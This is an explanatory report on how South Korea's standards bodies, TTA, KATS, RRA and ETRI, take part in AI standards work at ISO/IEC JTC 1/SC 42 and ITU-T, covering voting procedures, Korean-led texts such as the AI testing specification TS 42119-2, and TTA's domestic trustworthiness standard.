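# TTA and Korea's part in international AI standards at ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 and ITU-T

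## Who represents Korea in AI standards, and what TTA does

The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) is South Korea's standards, testing and certification body for information and communications technology (ICT). It adopts voluntary standards for the domestic market and does much of the committee work behind Korea's participation in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). All three now write standards for artificial intelligence (AI), which might set out how a company should manage the risks of its AI systems or how a laboratory should test one. Two government agencies hold the formal authority to represent Korea in these organizations, and TTA has no vote of its own for Korea in any of them. Researchers at institutes and universities write many of the technical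 texts.

### SC 42 and ITU-T

ISO is a non-governmental organization whose members are 170 national standards bodies, one per country. IEC is its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. In 1987 the two founded a joint committee for information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, which divides its field among subcommittees. Subcommittee 42, or SC 42, has covered artificial intelligence since 2017. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), it first met in April 2018 and is responsible for running JTC 1's programme of AI standards and guiding other ISO and IEC committees whose work involves AI. The American National Standards Institute runs SC 42's secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027.

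Only countries vote in SC 42, and each has one vote, cast by its national standards body. A country joins either as a participating member (P-member), which must vote, or as an observer. In October 2022, SC 42 had 36 participating and 14 observing countries, according to *인공지능 표준과 R&D, 국가 간 패권전쟁*, an article on AI standards and national rivalry by Young-im Cho (조) of Gachon University, a regular member of the Korean delegation.

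The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute explains the voting rules in a guide for its staff (ETRI, 2021). A new project needs a simple majority of the P-members, and at least five of them must commit to working on it. A draft international standard needs two thirds of the P-members' votes, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. Individual experts can register to join the working groups, which draft the standards, and may send proposals straight to the group's convenor. Proposals to the subcommittee must go through the national body, and at a plenary the other delegations treat whatever a delegate says as the country's position. A Korean engineer can therefore help draft a text in a working group, but needs a seat on Korea's national committee to influence the country's vote on it.

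ITU, by contrast, is a United Nations agency with 194 member states, but companies and research institutes can also join its standardization sector, ITU-T, in their own right. By July 2021, ITU-T had 267 of these "sector members". Both states and sector members may submit contributions, the written proposals that ITU-T's study groups use to draft their texts. If a text has regulatory content, ITU consults the member states, and 70 per cent of the replies must be in favour. Other texts go through a faster process in which sector members can also comment.

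SC 42 and ITU-T publish several kinds of document, and announcements often don't distinguish between them. For instance, ETRI researchers spent more than five years on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI system testing, which ETRI presents as a global standard. The document is a technical specification (TS), which needs less agreement than a full international standard. In the table, "normative" means that a document contains provisions a user can conform to.

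| Document | Agreement it needs | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two thirds of P-member votes, at most a quarter of all votes against | Normative; review at least every five years | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems |
| Technical Specification (TS) | Two thirds of P-members | Normative, for subjects still in development or short of full agreement; the committee reconsiders it within three years | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, on AI testing |
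| Technical Report (TR) | Simple majority of P-members | Information only, such as surveys and background | ISO/IEC TR 24028, on trustworthiness in AI |
| ITU-T Recommendation | Agreement among ITU members, with a consultation of states on regulatory matters | ITU-T's equivalent of an international standard; free of charge | ITU-T H.266, on video compression |

ITU and ISO/IEC can also publish the same text under different numbers. For example, a joint team wrote ITU's H.266, and ISO and IEC publish the same content as ISO/IEC 23090-3. A country that adds its ITU total to its ISO/IEC total may therefore count some work twice.

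### KATS, RRA, ETRI and TTA

The Korean Agency for Technology and Standards (KATS), an agency of the trade and industry ministry, represents Korea in ISO and IEC. It took over the membership in 1996 from the ministry bureau that had joined both organizations in 1963. Because JTC 1 is a joint committee of ISO and IEC, KATS is also Korea's member there, and it tells the meeting host and the committee secretary who is in the Korean delegation.

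The National Radio Research Agency (RRA) is under a different ministry, the Ministry of Science and ICT. It forms Korea's delegations to ITU-T, drawing on a standing Korea ITU committee that reviews national contributions. It also has a large part in JTC 1 because of a 2014 reform. According to Lee's *정보통신분야 국가표준(KS) 및 국제표준화(ISO/IEC JTC 1) 성과 분석*, a performance review from inside TTA, the government divided national standards among ministries, and the science ministry took over those for ICT. RRA's role therefore overlaps with that of KATS, which remains the member body. According to ETRI, the Korean committees that mirror JTC 1 and its subcommittees are under RRA. Experts can apply to RRA or KATS to join one of these committees, and either may issue the password for the working documents. For SC 29, which covers video and audio coding, they apply to RRA or TTA, and RRA gives the approval.

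ETRI is a government-funded institute that contributes mostly technical content. In November 2021 it had twelve internal groups to coordinate its work in formal standards bodies. One dealt only with SC 42, and its aims included getting ETRI's research into SC 42 standards and securing intellectual property. Researchers also have a personal incentive. In the 2021 staff appraisal, an approved international standard that began as a researcher's own draft earned 15 points, while an original standard at a domestic body such as TTA earned 3. As a sector member of ITU-T, ETRI can submit contributions there without going through the national delegation. Koreans held nine chair and vice-chair posts in ITU-T's study groups in 2021. Five of the nine came from ETRI, one from RRA and none from TTA.

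Separately, TTA sets domestic standards. According to Lee and Kim's *TTA 인공지능 기반기술 프로젝트그룹 표준화 동향 및 전략*, an assembly adopts these standards twice a year, and TTA had 8 technical committees with 56 project groups as of October 2025. One group, PG1005, covers basic AI technology. TTA standards are voluntary and are not Korean national standards (KS), which a government agency must issue.

All four bodies are involved in SC 6, the JTC 1 subcommittee for telecommunications between systems, which has its international secretariat in Korea. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Centres of expertise* lists KATS as the secretariat, but the contact address is an e-mail account at TTA, so TTA appears to do the office work. The chair, Shingak Kang, is from ETRI. SC 6 met in Seoul in April 2026 and set up an advisory group on AI that Korea had proposed. RRA announced the group, according to Financial News' *New AI Advisory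 Group Established* (2026).

### TTA's two designations

In April 2016 the government gave TTA two roles in ICT. As a cooperating organization for standards development (COSD), a status under the Industrial Standardization Act, it helps draft national standards. As a secretariat organization, it runs the Korean committees that deal with particular ISO, IEC and JTC 1 committees. DigitalToday reports that RRA has since extended both designations to 5 April 2031. Other bodies also have secretariat roles. KATS relies on the Korean Standards Association for intelligent transport systems and on the Korean Society of Automotive Engineers for road vehicles.

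In its COSD work, TTA mostly adopts international standards. It surveys demand, picks standards that Korean industry could use, edits the Korean versions and takes them to expert committees for review. It also checks whether older national standards are still useful; 212 came up for their five-year check in 2019.

As a secretariat, TTA spends much of its effort on ballots. ISO, IEC and JTC 1 ask their members to vote at each stage of a draft. According to Lee, TTA gathers the relevant experts' views, turns them into a national reply and submits it. Korea has to reply even to drafts of little interest to keep its full membership. The votes at intermediate stages matter more because replies can include comments, which TTA uses to try to get Korean technology into the text.

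Before a meeting, TTA forms a national delegation, analyses what other countries have submitted, sends contributions in response and gives each delegate a task. At the meeting, delegates must follow the head of delegation, who settles the Korean position when they disagree. Afterwards, the delegation reports its results and TTA passes them on to the companies concerned. Often an institute or a university, rather than TTA, has written the proposal that Korea is defending.

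The available figures on the scale of this work are all TTA's own counts, and they cover all of ICT, not just AI. In July 2020 TTA was running 32 committees with about 500 experts: 2 for ISO, 11 for IEC and 19 for JTC 1. In 2019 it formed 34 delegations, the international bodies adopted 22 standards that Korea had proposed, and Korea proposed about 17 new ones. Lee mentions AI among the fields of the 22 adopted standards, but Lee's examples concern the internet of things and software product lines.

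DigitalToday reports that TTA still manages 32 committees, along with 1,137 national standards. It also reports that since 2016 TTA has developed 328 national standards, hosted 47 international meetings in Korea and seen 172 international standards "led by South Korea" through to completion. DigitalToday does not define "led". The 172 standards average about 17 a year over the ten years, close to the 22 for 2019, so they are probably standards that Korea proposed and ISO or IEC adopted, not texts that TTA wrote.

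*국내외 ICT 표준화 효과 분석 및 지속 발전 전략 연구*, by three TTA employees, Bak, Park and Cha, gives figures for 2024. TTA supported 478 experts in international standards work that year, up from 100 in 2001, and 131 Korean experts held 285 leadership posts in the international bodies. Korea developed 40 ITU standards and won adoption for 21 in ISO/IEC JTC 1, on subjects including financial security, copyright protection and simultaneous interpretation. In Korea, TTA adopted 241 new standards of its own. The number of leadership posts is weaker evidence of Korea's influence than of its presence, since a post may be anything from the chair of a large committee to the leadership of a small group.

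### Who runs the Korean committee for SC 42

If SC 42 is one of the 32 committees, TTA coordinates Korea's main channel for AI standards in ISO and IEC. Otherwise, TTA's part in that channel is much smaller than one would expect from its overall figures.

The evidence for TTA is indirect. ETRI places the mirror committees for JTC 1's subcommittees under RRA, which renewed TTA's designation. But TTA does not run all of them. ETRI counted 22 subcommittees in JTC 1, while TTA had 19 JTC 1 committees in 2020, including one for JTC 1 as a whole. By those counts, other organizations ran the mirror committees for about four subcommittees. DigitalToday lists information security and the internet of things among TTA's committees but does not mention AI.

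The evidence for KATS is more direct. Cho writes that KATS formed the Korean expert committee for SC 42, which discusses and decides Korea's positions. Announcements from 2020 suggest that KATS shared this role with RRA. In April, Jo reported in *AI Data International Standards, Led by Korea* that the two agencies had jointly published the results of SC 42's fifth meeting, and ETNews reported that they did the same for the sixth. Korea sent 33 experts to each meeting. The four Jo names came from Gachon University, the data agency K-Data, ETRI and the University of Seoul.

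TTA's part is clearer in SC 6 and SC 24. RRA announced the SC 6 results of 2026 without KATS. According to *TTA, 메타버스 핵심기술 국제표준 선도* (박, 2026), TTA hosted the July 2026 plenary of SC 24, the computer graphics subcommittee, in Seoul and reported on it itself. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists a former Korean co-convenor in SC 42 under KATS, but this is very weak evidence of who manages SC 42 in Korea, because JTC 1 lists all officers by national body, whoever manages the committee at home.

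KATS most likely runs the Korean SC 42 committee, with RRA as a partner at least in 2020, but the evidence is not conclusive. It dates from 2020 to 2022 and does not identify the committee's secretariat, and the arrangement may have changed since. A Korean success in SC 42 can therefore be credited to TTA only where a source names TTA.

### Korea's public voice

The same division between two ministries is easy to see in public events. SC 42 held its plenary in Seoul in April 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). KATS hosted a much broader event, the International AI Standards Summit, on 2 and 3 December 2025. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) reports that the organizers expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries.

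ISO, IEC and ITU used the occasion to issue the Seoul Statement, which makes four commitments. The three organizations promised to bring social as well as technical questions into standards development, deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other, strengthen a community of diverse stakeholders around AI standards, and work with the public and private sectors on building AI skills and capacity. Korea hosted the event, but the commitments give no particular task to KATS or TTA.

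KATS was a natural host for ISO and IEC because it is the Korean member of both. The science ministry represents Korea at the ITU. After a meeting of ITU-T's security study group in June 2026, the ministry announced Korea's 14 new projects on AI, 6G security and digital identity, as reported in Telecompaper's *Korea advances AI and 6G security standards at ITU-T meeting*. In November 2026 the ministry also held a three-day AI standards event in Seoul, jointly with the intellectual property ministry. According to Park (박, 2026), in *피지컬AI·에이전틱AI 표준선점 논의...글로벌전문가 1000명 집결*, the event covered AI agents and "physical AI", meaning AI that operates robots and other machines. The agenda included the de facto standards that companies set among themselves, as well as those of ISO, IEC and ITU.

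## How Korean proposals on trustworthiness, risk and management reach SC 42

A Korean proposal usually starts with a researcher who has a draft and needs other countries to support it. SC 42 had 49 voting members by September 2025, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), so Korea's single vote counts for little by itself. The plan also lists the chair, the working-group convenors and their secretaries, none of whom represents Korea. Korea's influence on SC 42's texts seems to come mainly from its project editors, who write drafts and revise them as comments arrive.

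### From a Korean draft to a published standard

ETRI describes seven stages in its guide for staff. The table adds who acts for Korea at each one.

| Stage | What happens | Who acts for Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary work item | A majority of voting members agrees to explore a subject that is not ready for a full project | The researcher, usually through a working group |
| New work item proposal | Members vote on a form that sets out the project | KATS submits the proposal; the national committee settles Korea's vote |
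| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | The editor, if Korean, and Korean experts in the group |
| Committee draft | National bodies send comments, above all technical ones | The national committee writes Korea's comments; the editor deals with every country's |
| Draft International Standard | All national bodies vote | The national committee and KATS |
| Final draft | A second vote, lasting two months; a country that votes no must give technical reasons | The national committee and KATS |
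| Publication | ISO corrects printing errors and publishes within two months | Korean bodies can then adopt the text as a national standard |

For a technical specification, one vote on a final draft replaces the last two votes in the process for an international standard. A Korean editor has a lot of say over a document's structure and wording but does not represent Korea, because the ISO/IEC rules require all editors to set aside any national point of view.

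KATS is more likely than TTA to run the Korean committee for SC 42, so TTA's role is less clear. Its documented work on AI includes adopting Korean standards that could serve as drafts before SC 42's first stage, and helping turn published international standards into Korean ones after the last.

The April 2024 plenary in Seoul shows how the first two stages work. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 backed twelve editors for eleven projects there. Two were Korean, as many as from India and more than from any other country. Jonghong Jeon of ETRI became editor of a preliminary item on "trustworthiness fact labels". Young-Im Cho of Gachon University was nominated to edit a technical specification on lightweight AI systems, which need little computing power. The committee agreed to hold a second twelve-week ballot on that specification despite an objection from the United States, for which the resolution gives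 no reason. The 2025 business plan lists the specification, TS 42111, among existing projects, so the second ballot evidently succeeded.

KATS hosted the plenary and the Korea Testing Laboratory organized it. The committee thanked both, along with Cho and three other people, and did not mention TTA.

### A worked example: testing AI systems

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, the specification on AI testing, is the best documented Korean-led text in SC 42. Jeon first proposed it, according to ETRI, and edited it with Stuart Reid, a software testing specialist. Reid works for STA Testing Consulting, a company that came out of ETRI, but SC 42's list of officers places him under the British national body.

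AI testing falls under both SC 42, which covers AI, and SC 7, which covers software engineering and already had a series of testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119. The two subcommittees set up a joint group, JWG 2, which worked on the text for five years. In 2024 SC 7 proposed a separate standard on testing machine learning systems. At the Seoul plenary, SC 42 replied that this would overlap with a text JWG 2 was already writing, numbered 29119-11, which was probably TS 42119-2 under an earlier number. SC 42 preferred to drop the new project and asked for any missing material to go to JWG 2 instead.

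The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), went to a national vote from 9 June to 4 August 2025. ETRI dates the finished specification to 3 November 2025.

The specification adapts ordinary software testing to systems that learn from data. Testers can usually compare a conventional program's output with a written requirement, but a trained model can fail because of poor data even if its code is correct. According to the scope published by ISO/IEC, the document describes testing techniques for AI, explains how to use AI performance measures with them, and matches the testing processes to stages in an AI system's life cycle.

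Take a model that looks for tumours in X-rays. Following the approach ETRI describes, a tester would work roughly like this:

- List what could go wrong, such as a missed tumour, and spend the most effort on the most serious risks. This is risk-based testing.
- Check the training data for accuracy, completeness, bias and representativeness. If nearly all the X-rays come from one hospital, the model may do badly elsewhere.
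- Test the trained model itself, to see whether it performs acceptably in the setting where doctors will use it.
- Compare results across groups, for instance by sex or age, to find unfair differences.
- Make small, deliberate changes to the images to see whether they can fool the model. This is adversarial testing.
- Keep checking after the hospital starts using the system, since performance can fall as patients or equipment change. Testers call this drift.

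The tester also has to keep records. ISO/IEC list audits, regulatory submissions and safety cases among the document's uses, and all of these depend on tests that someone else can repeat.

ETRI calls TS 42119-2 the first standard to define test methods for the whole life of an AI system. That claim needs qualifying, because ISO and IEC published guidelines on testing AI-based systems in 2020. *원자력발전소 운전지원을 위한 인공지능 모델의 신뢰성*, a Korean paper on AI in nuclear power plants, cites them. Those guidelines were only a technical report, whereas TS 42119-2 is normative. ETRI also expects the specification to support the testing of high-risk systems under Korea's AI Basic Act and the EU's AI Act, but it is voluntary and binds nobody until a law, a regulator or a customer refers to it.

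The money came from two research projects on AI medical devices, under a programme that Korea's food and drug safety ministry supports. ETRI's account of the work doesn't mention TTA.

### Red teams, labels and data quality

Jeon is also editing Part 7 of the same series, on red teaming. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, for example by trying to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is meant to define the terms, help testers identify risks and lines of attack, and explain how to plan and carry out an assessment. ETRI has been trying out the approach in medicine with Asan Medical Center in Seoul, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. Its partners also include Naver, KT and LG AI Research.

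The red-teaming text is still at an early stage. ISO registered it as a new project in April 2025, and the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards institute, still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026. ETRI's target for completion is December 2027. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, on systems that generate text from prompts, already builds on the red-teaming text, which is Part 7. Singapore proposed Part 8, as IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports, so the series is not all Korean work. ETRI numbers a future part on benchmarks 42119-11, while SC 42's business plan numbers it 42119-10.

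The trustworthiness fact label, the 42117 series, would show consumers how trustworthy an AI system is, much as a food label shows nutrition. A company could supply the information itself, or a third party could check and certify it. ETRI is also considering adding the system's carbon emissions. In August 2025 ETRI said it was leading the development of the series, but the last stage on record is the preliminary item from Seoul. The label's developers must also decide which facts should count and how to make them readable for shoppers, questions that a testing method can avoid. ETRI did not settle these questions in its announcement.

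The work on data quality is much further along. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data for analytics and machine learning in six parts, and Suwook Ha of ETRI led Part 1, on concepts and terms. In August 2024 ETRI listed Parts 1, 3 and 4 as finished, in an announcement that describes a leading Korean role only for Part 1. SC 42 published Part 2, on measuring data quality, in November 2024 and Part 5, on governance, in February 2025. Part 6, a technical report on visualizing data quality, had a target of August 2025 but was not among the publications in that year's business plan.

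Ha's research is also the closest documented link between a Korean-led SC 42 text and TTA. In an ETRI project funded by the science ministry, the same researchers worked on AI data standards in both SC 42 and a TTA project group. This does not show that a TTA text went to SC 42.

Korea's position in SC 42 depends on very few people. ETRI (2025) lists only Jeon and Ha as staff responsible for international standards at SC 42, and both also cover other committees. The internal SC 42 group that ETRI had in 2021 is missing from its 2025 list of twelve groups. Jeon, who sits on Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, has called for a national strategy on AI standards and more long-term investment.

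### Risk management and management systems

Korea has a much smaller documented part in two of SC 42's most widely relevant standards. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing the risks of AI. It applies ISO's general approach to risk, in which an organization identifies its risks, judges how serious they are, decides what to do about them and keeps the results under review. Organizations cannot be certified against it because it contains no requirements. There is no record of a Korean editor or proposal for it.

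ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, does set requirements, which apply to the organization and not to a particular product. The organization needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits and a process for improvement. According to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, organizations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI can apply the standard. Since July 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set rules for the bodies that audit and certify these organizations.

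Korea's documented connection to 42001 is as a user of the standard. *표준협회, KT DS에 AI경영시스템 국제표준 ISO/IEC 42001 인증 수여* (Joo [주], 2026) reports that the Korean Standards Association certified KT DS, an IT company, in October 2026. The certificate covers the management of two groups of AI products, some of which the association had already tested under its own "AI+" scheme. When SC 42 began work in Seoul on guidance for auditing 42001, it chose an editor from Japan, Yonosuke Harada. Korea may well have voted and commented on both standards, as every voting member can, but that doesn't amount to writing them.

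### TTA's trustworthiness standard

TTA has used SC 42's work in a standard of its own. On 6 December 2023 it adopted "Requirements to enhancing trustworthiness for AI systems", Korea's first voluntary industry standard on the subject, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *국내 최초 인공지능 신뢰성 단체표준 제정* (2023). Its number is TTAK.KO-10.1497, which Lee and Kim, writing from inside TTA, confirm. The standard draws on the government's AI ethics principles of 2020 and on a series of guidebooks for developers. It has 15 requirements:

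| Subject | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Management | 1. Plan and carry out risk management; 2. set up AI governance; 3. plan trustworthiness tests; 4. make the system traceable and record changes |
| Data | 5. Provide detailed information on the data; 6. check for abnormal data; 7. remove bias from training data |
| Model | 8. Check open-source libraries for security and compatibility; 9. remove bias from the model; 10. prepare defences against attacks on the model; 11. describe the model and explain its results |
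| System and users | 12. Remove bias that arises in implementation; 13. build a safe mode and a procedure for reporting problems; 14. help users understand explanations; 15. explain what the service covers and whom or what users are dealing with |

Adopting the standard is voluntary, but anyone who wants to conform to it must meet all 15. TTA made them mandatory with the high-risk systems in a draft AI law in mind.

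TTA's concepts come largely from international standards. Shin & Kim name ISO/IEC 22989 as the source for terms, TR 24028 for trustworthiness and 23894 for risk management. TTA's life cycle has the same stages as the one in 22989, from inception to retirement. TR 24028 defines trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", as quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020*. TTA divides trustworthiness into twelve characteristics. Seven, including safety, privacy and transparency, are also among the examples from TR 24028 in Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The other five are robustness, explainability, predictability, controllability and fairness, and 22989 defines the first four.

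TTA's Requirement 10, for example, makes a defence against attacks on the model compulsory. ISO/IEC's TR 24028, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), surveys typical threats to AI systems and ways to reduce them, but as a technical report it does not require any of these measures. Shin & Kim do not link individual requirements to passages in the international texts, so the two documents can be matched here only by subject.

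In this case, TTA brought SC 42's concepts into Korea. This makes compliance easier for companies that have to follow both sets of rules, but it gives Korea no extra say over the international ones. With TS 42119-2, by contrast, a Korean researcher brought a proposal to SC 42 and other countries helped to shape it.

No TTA text submitted to SC 42 is on record. TTA did submit an English version of its guidebook to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as part of its comments while NIST was drafting its AI risk framework. A later NIST document (2024) matches the 67 points that developers check under the guidebook's 2023 edition with parts of the finished framework, which helps companies use the two together. This comparison is not evidence that NIST took anything from TTA, and NIST is not part of SC 42.

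### Gaps in TTA's AI standards, and a plan for physical AI

If TTA sent SC 42 texts of its own, most would probably come from PG1005, its project group for basic AI technology. The group had produced 19 standards and 9 technical reports by mid-2025, and had met 48 times by October. Lee and Kim sorted the standards by type and found them fragmented. Seven are data models, which specify how to organize information, six are lists of requirements, and only six cover system architectures, protocols and tests combined. Other TTA groups had written 16 more AI standards, on subjects from fish diseases to ships, so the groups also risk duplicating or contradicting each other.

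Lee and Kim propose that a group work in a fixed order, writing first the requirements, then the architecture, protocols and data models needed to build the system, and finally tests to check the result. Their model is TTA's series on smart-city data hubs, which has separate parts for requirements, architecture, interfaces and conformity tests. The trustworthiness standard shows the need for tests, because when TTA adopted its 15 requirements in 2023, a standard procedure for checking them was still only planned. TS 42119-2 could now supply some of the methods. For instance, Requirement 10 calls for defences against attacks, and adversarial testing can check whether they work.

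TTA is also preparing a way for Korean industry to bring proposals to the international committees, beginning with physical AI. In October 2026 it held a seminar with KOSA, the Korea AI and software industry association. Han (한, 2026), in *피지컬 AI 국제표준 선점 나선다…KOSA·TTA, 산업계 협력 강화*, reports that a forum of about 20 companies, set up that August, will write the first drafts on terms, data management, and ways to check whether a robot trained in simulation also works safely in the real world. TTA and KOSA want these drafts to become TTA standards, then national standards, and finally international proposals.

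The advantage of this route is that companies would have tried the rules before Korea proposed them abroad, but it takes a long time. TS 42119-2 took five years in JWG 2 alone, and ETRI's account of it includes no earlier TTA or national standard. During two rounds of adoption at home, another country could start a text on the same subject, and Korean experts would then be commenting on that country's draft.

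## How Korean AI contributions go through ITU-T

Under TTA and KOSA's plan for physical AI, a text must go through two rounds of adoption in Korea before it goes abroad. The route into ITU-T is much shorter for sector members such as ETRI, which can contribute without TTA's help or a national committee's consent.

### The two routes into a meeting

Each ITU-T study group covers one field, such as security or future networks, and divides it into long-running research topics called "Questions". A Question contains work items, which are texts in preparation. To start a work item, a member submits a contribution with a form describing the planned text, and the study group or one of its working parties must agree.

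On the national route, a contribution first goes to the Korea ITU committee, which the science ministry set up. The committee has a group for each ITU-T study group, and experts can apply to join through the group's chair or secretary. A company with a proposal on AI security would therefore start with the Korean group for Study Group 17. RRA is in charge of forming the delegation, but according to ETRI's 2021 guide, the matching group handles the details of choosing delegates and reviewing national contributions. If delegates face a major decision during the meeting abroad, they consult each other or check the official position with Korea.

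ETRI's researchers can skip this process by registering for the meeting under ETRI's own membership and uploading their contribution directly to ITU's website. The form lists ETRI as the source and Korea as the country, so a document with "Korea" on its cover is not necessarily a national position.

TTA's work on the national route seems to be secretarial and advisory. In 2014 a TTA researcher was general secretary of the committee's ITU-T wing, according to the author note in Park (박) and Lee (이), *ITU-T TSAG 및 RevCom 국제회의*. According to an ITU biography, Jongbong Park joined TTA in 2001 and advised the Korean government on its positions at ITU and in the Asia-Pacific region. This evidence is old, and TTA's formal role in the committee may have changed, but TTA staff were still handling some of the Asia-Pacific region's proposals in 2024.

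The direct route limits what TTA can coordinate, because ETRI does not have to show its text to anyone on the Korea ITU committee beforehand. TTA can offer advice but has no veto. ETRI has its own arrangements for avoiding clashes. In 2021, six of its twelve internal standards groups dealt with ITU-T. They wrote and reviewed contributions together, agreed on a strategy and chose a head for ETRI's delegation.

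### How ITU-T approves a text

ITU-T has two approval procedures, and a Recommendation has the same status under both. The traditional procedure covers regulatory texts and includes a consultation of states. It is also the default when a text's scope is in doubt. The alternative procedure is faster and covers other texts. A study group can move a text from one procedure to the other by consensus.

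ITU (2024) sets out the traditional procedure in its rules, known as Resolution 1:

- The study group or a working party "determines" that the draft is mature.
- At least three months before the next study group meeting, ITU announces that the group will seek approval there, and asks member states whether it may consider doing so.
- At least 70 per cent of the replies must say yes. Only clear answers count, and the group can also go ahead if nobody replies.
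- At the meeting, the member states' delegations must approve the text without opposition. A delegation that has doubts can abstain, put a reservation on record or ask for up to four more weeks.

The study group can consider approving the text if at least 70 per cent of the states that reply to the consultation are in favour (for example, 28 of 40). A single delegation at the meeting can still block the text. Sector members cannot reply to the consultation, so ETRI depends on the Korean government at this point.

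The alternative procedure can finish without another meeting. Once the study group "consents" to a draft, ITU posts it for a last call for comments. If the comments only point out typographical errors, the text is approved. Otherwise the chair and the experts work through the comments, and the revised draft goes to a further review or to the next study group meeting.

ETRI's guide is still a sound outline of both procedures. According to the Internet Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024), the assembly did not change Resolution 1. The alternative procedure is set out separately in Recommendation A.8, and ITU (2024) lists the January 2024 edition as in force. That edition simplifies some deadlines and clarifies copyright clearance, but according to its summary (ITU, 2024), it does not modify the procedure.

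Resolution 1 could change in 2028. African, Asia-Pacific and former Soviet countries all proposed amendments to it, and the assembly referred them to ITU-T's advisory group, TSAG, for discussion. The most disputed idea would let regional groups write Recommendations for their own regions. ITU lists the revision as a low priority.

### The 2024 assembly and its AI resolution

The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly meets every four years to decide what ITU-T should work on. Countries usually make their proposals through six regional groups, and the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT) coordinates those from the Asia-Pacific region. For the October 2024 assembly in New Delhi, the Asia-Pacific group proposed a new resolution on standards "to ensure Artificial Intelligence Safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs". APT (2024) lists a lead contact from China Telecom and supporting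 contacts from India, Malaysia and Iran, but none from Korea.

The assembly adopted a narrower text, ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), which covers AI technologies "in support of" telecommunications and ICT. It instructs the study groups to continue applying AI to such matters as network operation, energy use, reliability and security. It mentions trustworthiness only in the preamble. APT's list marks the region's proposal as agreed by the plenary, but this is true only in the sense that the assembly adopted a resolution on AI.

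Lee, Cha and Kim of TTA explain the outcome in *WTSA-24(2024 세계전기통신표준화총회) 결과로 본 글로벌 ICT 표준화 전망*. The Asia-Pacific countries wanted to focus on trustworthiness and safety, while the former Soviet countries wanted support for building up an AI industry. The United States, Canada and Australia were also involved in the proposals. The subject they could all agree on was AI that supports telecommunications.

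Lee and colleagues attribute this to a lasting political division. The United States and like-minded countries want to protect their technology and keep markets free, whereas governments in many developing countries direct the sector themselves. An AI resolution failed at ITU's top-level conference in 2018 because of this division, and the one that passed in 2022 was very general. ITU-T also does not standardize algorithms, so Lee and colleagues expect it to keep to applications such as predicting disasters.

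Telefónica's *The World Standardization Assembly. The future of innovation* puts more weight on ITU's mandate. According to the Spanish operator, Western countries want ITU to deal with new technologies only where telecommunications networks use them, while most other countries think it may standardize any ICT. The two explanations are compatible. A broad resolution on AI safety would also have taken ITU-T into SC 42's field, and Resolution 101 notes that many other organizations are writing AI standards.

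Trustworthiness remained on ITU-T's agenda. In a separate decision, the assembly told study groups including 13, 17 and 20 to set up a way to coordinate their work on "trust" and "trustworthiness" and to report to TSAG. According to the Internet Society, the assembly also declined to move all security work on connected devices into Study Group 17, so several groups can still claim part of the subject.

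Korea's own contribution to the assembly was mostly on other subjects. Koreans were the lead contacts for eight of the 45 Asia-Pacific proposals:

| Lead contact | Proposals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ETRI staff | New resolutions on the metaverse and on sustainable digital transformation | Both adopted |
| Heung Youl Youm, Soonchunhyang University | Revisions on cybersecurity and on spam | Both agreed |
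| Heung Youl Youm | New resolutions on digital identity and on post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers | Turned into "actions", without a new resolution |
| Minah Lee, TTA | TSAG's powers between assemblies; removal of an old resolution on recognizing members' work | Both agreed |

TTA led on two procedural points, while ETRI and a university led on technology. Another TTA employee, Kihun Kim, helped with a proposal on protecting telecommunications users.

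Korea has since been cautious about giving ITU a wider role in AI. ETRI (2026) reports that at a regional meeting in spring 2026 to prepare for ITU's next top-level conference, India, Vietnam and China wanted to update the general AI resolution of 2022, for instance to cover generative AI. Korea, Japan and Australia thought the existing text was enough, and the meeting ended without agreement.

Korean researchers are active in the drafting. Study Group 13, which works on future networks, became ITU-T's lead group for AI in 2024, and Kangchan Lee of ETRI chairs the body that coordinates AI work across the study groups. In February 2026 another ETRI researcher became editor of a planned Recommendation on offering AI agents as a cloud service. A government and its industry can submit a single contribution together, as China Telecom, the Chinese ministry MIIT and ZTE did with *Coordinated implementation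 of WTSA Resolution 101 on AI technologies* (2025), which they sent to TSAG.

### AI security in Study Group 17

Korea's AI work in ITU-T is easiest to follow in Study Group 17, which covers security. Youm chaired the group in 2021, and Korea sends large delegations to its meetings. In December 2025, Korea had 76 of the 482 experts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ITU-T SG17 International Meeting Held in Geneva*. It submitted 80 of the 221 contributions, compared with China's 84 and Japan's 9. The science ministry called Korea's 80 contributions "technologies", so the word probably means contributions in its announcements.

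Participants at the same meeting provisionally agreed to create Question 16, a research topic on AI security. Its planned scope included protecting AI systems themselves, generative models, deepfake detection and the security of fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular task). Korea wanted to add AI agents and physical AI.

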